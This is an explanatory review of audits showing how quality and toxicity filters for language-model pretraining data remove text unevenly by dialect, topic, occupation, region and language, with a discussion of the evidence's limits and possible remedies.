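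### How a preference enters a scorer

There are at least four routes:

- **The reference set.** A fairly narrow group of people wrote the texts that usually serve as a classifier's examples. As Gururangan and colleagues point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, and British and American news outlets top the list. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and less likely to come from rural areas.
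- **The rubric.** FineWeb-Edu's grader looked for material suited to school lessons. A diary or a band's tour blog can be well written and still score low.
- **The grader's own training.** *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reviews research in which language models associated tweets in African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime. A grader with such associations could mark a page down for its dialect, even if the rubric never mentions dialect. The size of the effect is uncertain, because one dataset behind this research pairs sentences that differ in vocabulary and formality as well as dialect.
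- **The language the model knows best.** QuRating's prompts told the grader to ignore what language a text was in, but the resulting scorer still favoured English Wikipedia articles over those in other languages.

It is easy to read too much into the audits by confusing three different claims. Unequal removal means a filter discards a larger share of one group's text than of another's. Unequal performance means the trained model works less well for that group, for instance by misunderstanding questions in its dialect. Harm means people end up worse off, which also depends on what they use the model for. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A model might learn a dialect well from the few pages that pass the filter, or learn it badly because the web had little of it even before filtering.

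### Student newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which scores text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. For 968 of the schools they also had data on enrolment, local house prices, education and how rural the county was. A regression estimated how a school's average score changed with each factor while the others stayed the same. Each of these differences went with a score about one percentage point higher:

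- a county population that was 14 percentage points more urban;
- 17 percentage points more college graduates among local adults;
- house prices twice as high;
- four times as many students.

Each effect is small, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in an entirely urban county would score about 12 points higher than one in an entirely rural county if house prices nearby were also four times as high and the share of graduates 50 percentage points higher. Under GPT-3's random threshold, a gap of that size can nearly double an article's chance of being kept, from 0.8% at a score of 0.28 to 1.5% at 0.40.

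However, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the regression did not adjust for what the articles were about. Subject had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. If urban schools published more about politics, that could account for part of their advantage. Using "I", "we" or "you" in these pieces lowered the score by five points. The sample also covers only schools that used one company's website template.

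Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing:

- **Accuracy:** the scores of 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones had nearly the same distribution.
- **Examiners' grades:** on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, the correlation with the official grade was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than essays on the question that served as the baseline.
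- **Literary prizes:** among Pulitzer winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction.

The filter may still have chosen useful training text, since agreement with human judgement is a poor predictor of its usefulness. But the comparison makes it hard to justify the exclusions by saying that the rejected writing was worse.

### Website owners, their work and their regions

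In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it where they could. They then took one other page at random from each site and ran ten filters on those pages: four classifiers with different reference sets, a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia, a set of hand-written rules, and four language identifiers.

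For the scorers they simulated a strict cut-off that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a loose one that removes only the bottom 10%. If a scorer treated all groups alike, every group's figure would be 10%. The table shows the extremes among 50 topics:

| Scorer and reference set | Kept most by the strict cut-off | Removed most by the loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: Wikipedia, web pages and books | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
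| Classifier: pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Classifier: pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Classifier: Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and other services, 22% |
| Perplexity: Wikipedia | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

The last two scorers share a reference set, but the correlation between their topic rankings was only 0.38. Whose pages a filter keeps therefore depends on both the kind of scorer and its reference set.

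Differences between occupations largely matched the differences between topics. The classifier based on Wikipedia, web pages and books kept 38% of correspondents' pages under the strict cut-off and removed 33% of home inspectors' pages under the loose one. All five scorers gave slightly lower scores, on average, to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

Nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, even within a topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's average score and its gross domestic product.

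Region mattered most for language identification. One of the four identifiers, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this gap, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring topic about industrial equipment. But all four identifiers still gave Asian sites the lowest scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. Some of the pages were in English but full of foreign names, which the software misidentified, and others gave the same content in two languages. The audit probably understates the problem, because it included only pages that had already passed a lenient test for English.

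QuRating applied its own scorers to the same websites and sampled 10% of the pages by each criterion. Sampling for educational value kept 16% of pages about research and universities and 6% of those about women's fashion. Sampling for required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who described themselves as a "mommy", a crafter or a quilter. Rates varied less by region, from 8% to 13%. All these gaps grew much wider when QuRating took only the top-rated pages.

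### African American Language

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined a cruder filter. Google's C4 dataset leaves out any page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words, many of them sexual. To estimate its effect by dialect, they used a model that had learned from 60 million tweets which words are typical of neighbourhoods with different ethnic make-ups. These are the shares of documents the word list removed:

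| Most likely variety of English | Removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Many of the documents the list removed were not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 excluded documents, only 31% were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists on web text.

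A learned filter may favour one dialect even though it has no list of forbidden words. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier, DCLM's, the four QuRating criteria, a toxicity classifier and a language identifier. It compared their scores for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, and what it calls White Mainstream English. The test used 235,490 documents from a large web dataset that a tweet-based model had confidently assigned to each variety. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average.

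The effect of a gap in average scores on removal rates depends on the cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that keeps half of the higher-scoring group's documents keeps 38% of the other group's, a ratio of 1.3. A stricter cut-off that keeps 10% of the first group's documents keeps 5.7% of the second's, a ratio of nearly 1.8, so the same small preference has a larger relative effect.

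Deas and colleagues classed about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb with an educational filter. Judging by these shares of the finished datasets, a document in African American Language was roughly a thirtieth as likely as an average one to pass the filter.

All these numbers depend on the tweet-based model, which often mislabels documents. Three speakers of African American Language checked 1,054 of the C4 documents it had picked out, and found features of the variety in only 23 to 45% of them, depending on the model's confidence. The share was lowest where the model was most confident, and the test of 16 filters used documents from that range. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter has good reason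 to remove. The documents labelled as African American Language in the test were also about a third shorter than the others, and short documents score lower on many filters. The test is therefore good evidence that filters discard most of the web text this model labels as African American Language, but much weaker evidence about how they treat the dialect itself.

A second experiment in *Data Caricatures* avoids the labelling problem by using text from known sources: conversation transcripts, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than the other two sources. Scores for a dialect therefore vary with the kind of text, and the kind that most filters favoured is rare on the web. The experiment did not include a mainstream counterpart for each source, such as lyrics from other genres, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of genre either.

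Filtering also only partly explains the scarcity. African American Language made up just 0.11% of documents even in the version of C4 without the word list, by the same model's estimate. The list reduced this to about 0.07%.

### Text about a group

Filters against toxic text can also remove writing about a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two learned classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. The word list behind C4's filter flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61% of mentions of women and 47% of mentions of men. It flagged 99% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged only 8% and 0.4% of the same sentences, so the problem in that case was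 the word list rather than learned filters in general.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they show which filters flagged those sentences rather than how often a filter removes mentions of each group.

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the filters and other safety models disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower for flagged text as a whole. The students would have kept some sentences because they contained practical health information, political opinions or first-hand accounts of discrimination.

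### Filters for other languages

Pages in languages other than English often first go through rules designed for English prose. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred language model, reports that the default rules removed 21.3% of its collections of Arabic literature. The developers then lifted a word limit and made the check for common words ignore diacritics, the small marks that show vowels and other features of pronunciation. With these changes, the rules removed only 4.3%.

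Building a quality classifier for a new language requires ratings or examples in that language. A language model can provide the ratings, as in JQL, the multilingual method introduced in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025). *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compares JQL with a classifier built for Romanian alone. A seven-billion-parameter model did better after further training on text selected by either method than on unfiltered Romanian text, and the Romanian classifier gave the best results on every benchmark. But that classifier selected only 6.4 billion tokens, too few to train a model from scratch.

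The other option is to use a reference set. FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered dataset in 20 languages, was built this way, using the usual procedure. For each language, up to 80,000 positive examples came from sources such as translated exam questions, instructions and chats. The filter kept 10% of documents in languages with plenty of web text. The embeddings came from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages.

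With a multilingual embedding like this, a classifier can also score text in a language absent from its examples, as Seto and colleagues found with English ones. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested this in April 2026. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of French, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, chosen by different classifiers. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three of the languages, with 10% of documents retained:

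| Languages in the classifier's examples | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 39.54 | 36.35 | 40.24 |
| The target language only | 40.89 | 37.53 | 41.90 |
| Many languages | 40.64 | 38.55 | 42.36 |
| Many languages, with fairly good pages as negatives | 41.47 | 38.87 | – |
| Nordic languages only | 41.51 | – | – |
| Romance languages except French | 40.59 | – | – |

A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic selected French text at least as well as one trained on French. Its 0.6-point lead means little, because changing the random seed for the classifier's examples shifted French accuracy by 0.8 points. Multilingual classifiers also did better in Spanish and Chinese, but the reason is unclear because they had more positive examples, and more varied ones, as well as more languages. These results suggest that a developer can filter a language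 without collecting examples in it, provided that the embedding model handles the language well. It may not do so for the languages where developers most need this method.

Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have learned to recognise formatting that is the same in every language, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles or chat templates, so its transfer between languages may not show that it measures quality in general. Its positive training examples also included translated MMLU questions and Include, a multilingual knowledge test, and the evaluation used versions of both. In French, the Nordic classifier raised accuracy on Include from 38.7% to 45.4% but lowered it on HellaSwag from 48.8% to 46.7%. English educational filters show a similar pattern.

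Strict filters also suit some languages better than others. In French, keeping 15% of documents instead of 10% raised accuracy with the multilingual classifier from 40.6% to 42.1%. Arabic had less web text, so keeping 10% meant repeating each document ten times. Accuracy was then 37.0%, compared with 37.6% when the developers kept 56%. A single cut-off for all languages would therefore put those with less web text at a disadvantage.

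Filtering one language can help others in the same model. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a Korean company filtered only the Korean part of a multilingual training set. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered set did better in every language tested.

All these experiments measure average benchmark scores in each language. They do not show whose French or Arabic the classifiers kept, so a filter that raises the average score in French could still discard most of the French written in Senegal or Haiti.

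### From removal to performance

None of the audits of dialect, occupation and region trained models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared how well those models served each group. QuRating did train models, but did not break down the results by group. Very few studies have made this comparison, and the existing evidence is indirect.

The model that Penedo and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting Reddit posts, which are mostly informal, but they did not separate the posts by dialect. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which filtering by identity terms made models work worse for the affected community. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study of models trained on images and captions. Restricting the captions to English raised scores on tests centred on Western countries but lowered performance for poorer groups that were already under-represented.

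Bias in a finished model does not prove that a filter caused it. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model pretrained on C4 was more likely to give favourable answers about Jewish people than about Arabs. C4 itself had more positive words near "Jewish" than near "Arab", but they noted that they had not shown a causal link.

To test this directly, a researcher could train one model on filtered text and another on a random sample of the same size, then compare their losses on held-out writing from each dialect or region. Asking both models the same questions in several dialects would show whether a higher loss leads to worse answers.

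The gap in model performance between dialects of English may be smaller than the gap in how often filters remove them, because the dialects share most of their vocabulary and grammar, and large models can learn a good deal from a small amount of text. A real gap in performance is still plausible, since local knowledge and rare expressions may appear only in the pages a filter discards.

Harm to these writers is even harder to infer, because they may not want more of their writing in the training data. Lucy and colleagues note that some would rather be left out for reasons of copyright or consent. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so speakers of a dialect may find it more useful for a chatbot to understand the dialect than to imitate it.

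More text in African American Language would not guarantee a fair picture of it. The three annotators recognised the dialect in some of the filtered C4 texts, and thought 51% of those were probably not by a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts that borrowed the style. The annotators also judged that about a quarter reinforced stereotypes, though they hardly agreed on which ones.

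### Reducing the differences

Developers can fairly reply that many of these differences reflect subject matter. In the regressions by Lucy and colleagues, topic often had a stronger effect on the quality classifiers' scores than region or whether the author was an individual. A developer who wants a model to know more science has a reason to favor pages by researchers over pages by estate agents.

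Different groups of people often write about different subjects, so a filter that favors some subjects also favors some groups. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of news pages and 5% of pages about homes, whoever wrote them. If one group's pages are 80% news and 20% about homes, and another's are 20% news and 80% about homes, the filter keeps 25% of the first group's pages and 10% of the second's.

Selecting the same share of every topic would remove this kind of difference. It should lower benchmark scores only slightly if the developer then sets the mix deliberately, since Wettig, Lo and colleagues got better results by fixing the mix first and using the classifier only within each category. It would not help if one group's news pages also scored lower than the other's because of dialect or style. The audits did not test topic-balanced selection directly, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

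Random sampling is another partial remedy. With QuRating's educational scores, sampling gave the same average benchmark score as taking only the top-rated pages, and it discarded pages from different groups at much more similar rates. Repeating higher-rated pages while keeping lower-rated ones once should have a similar effect. Language identification software could judge each paragraph separately, so that a Chinese translation at the bottom of a page does not disqualify the English text above it.

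No remedy makes the selection neutral. Without a filter, the data still comes from people who have the time, equipment and confidence to publish online. Replacing the classifier with prize juries would bring in the juries' preferences. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 count which found that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes had gone to white authors and 84% to men. They conclude that no collection of text is truly general-purpose, and ask developers to explain what they chose and why. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often each filter flags text about each group.

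Such checks need little compute. The sampled pages in AboutMe contain about 3.5 billion words, so a classifier with 110 million parameters could score them all with around 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the compute for the seven-billion-parameter training run in *DataComp-LM*. A developer could run such a check before choosing a cut-off.
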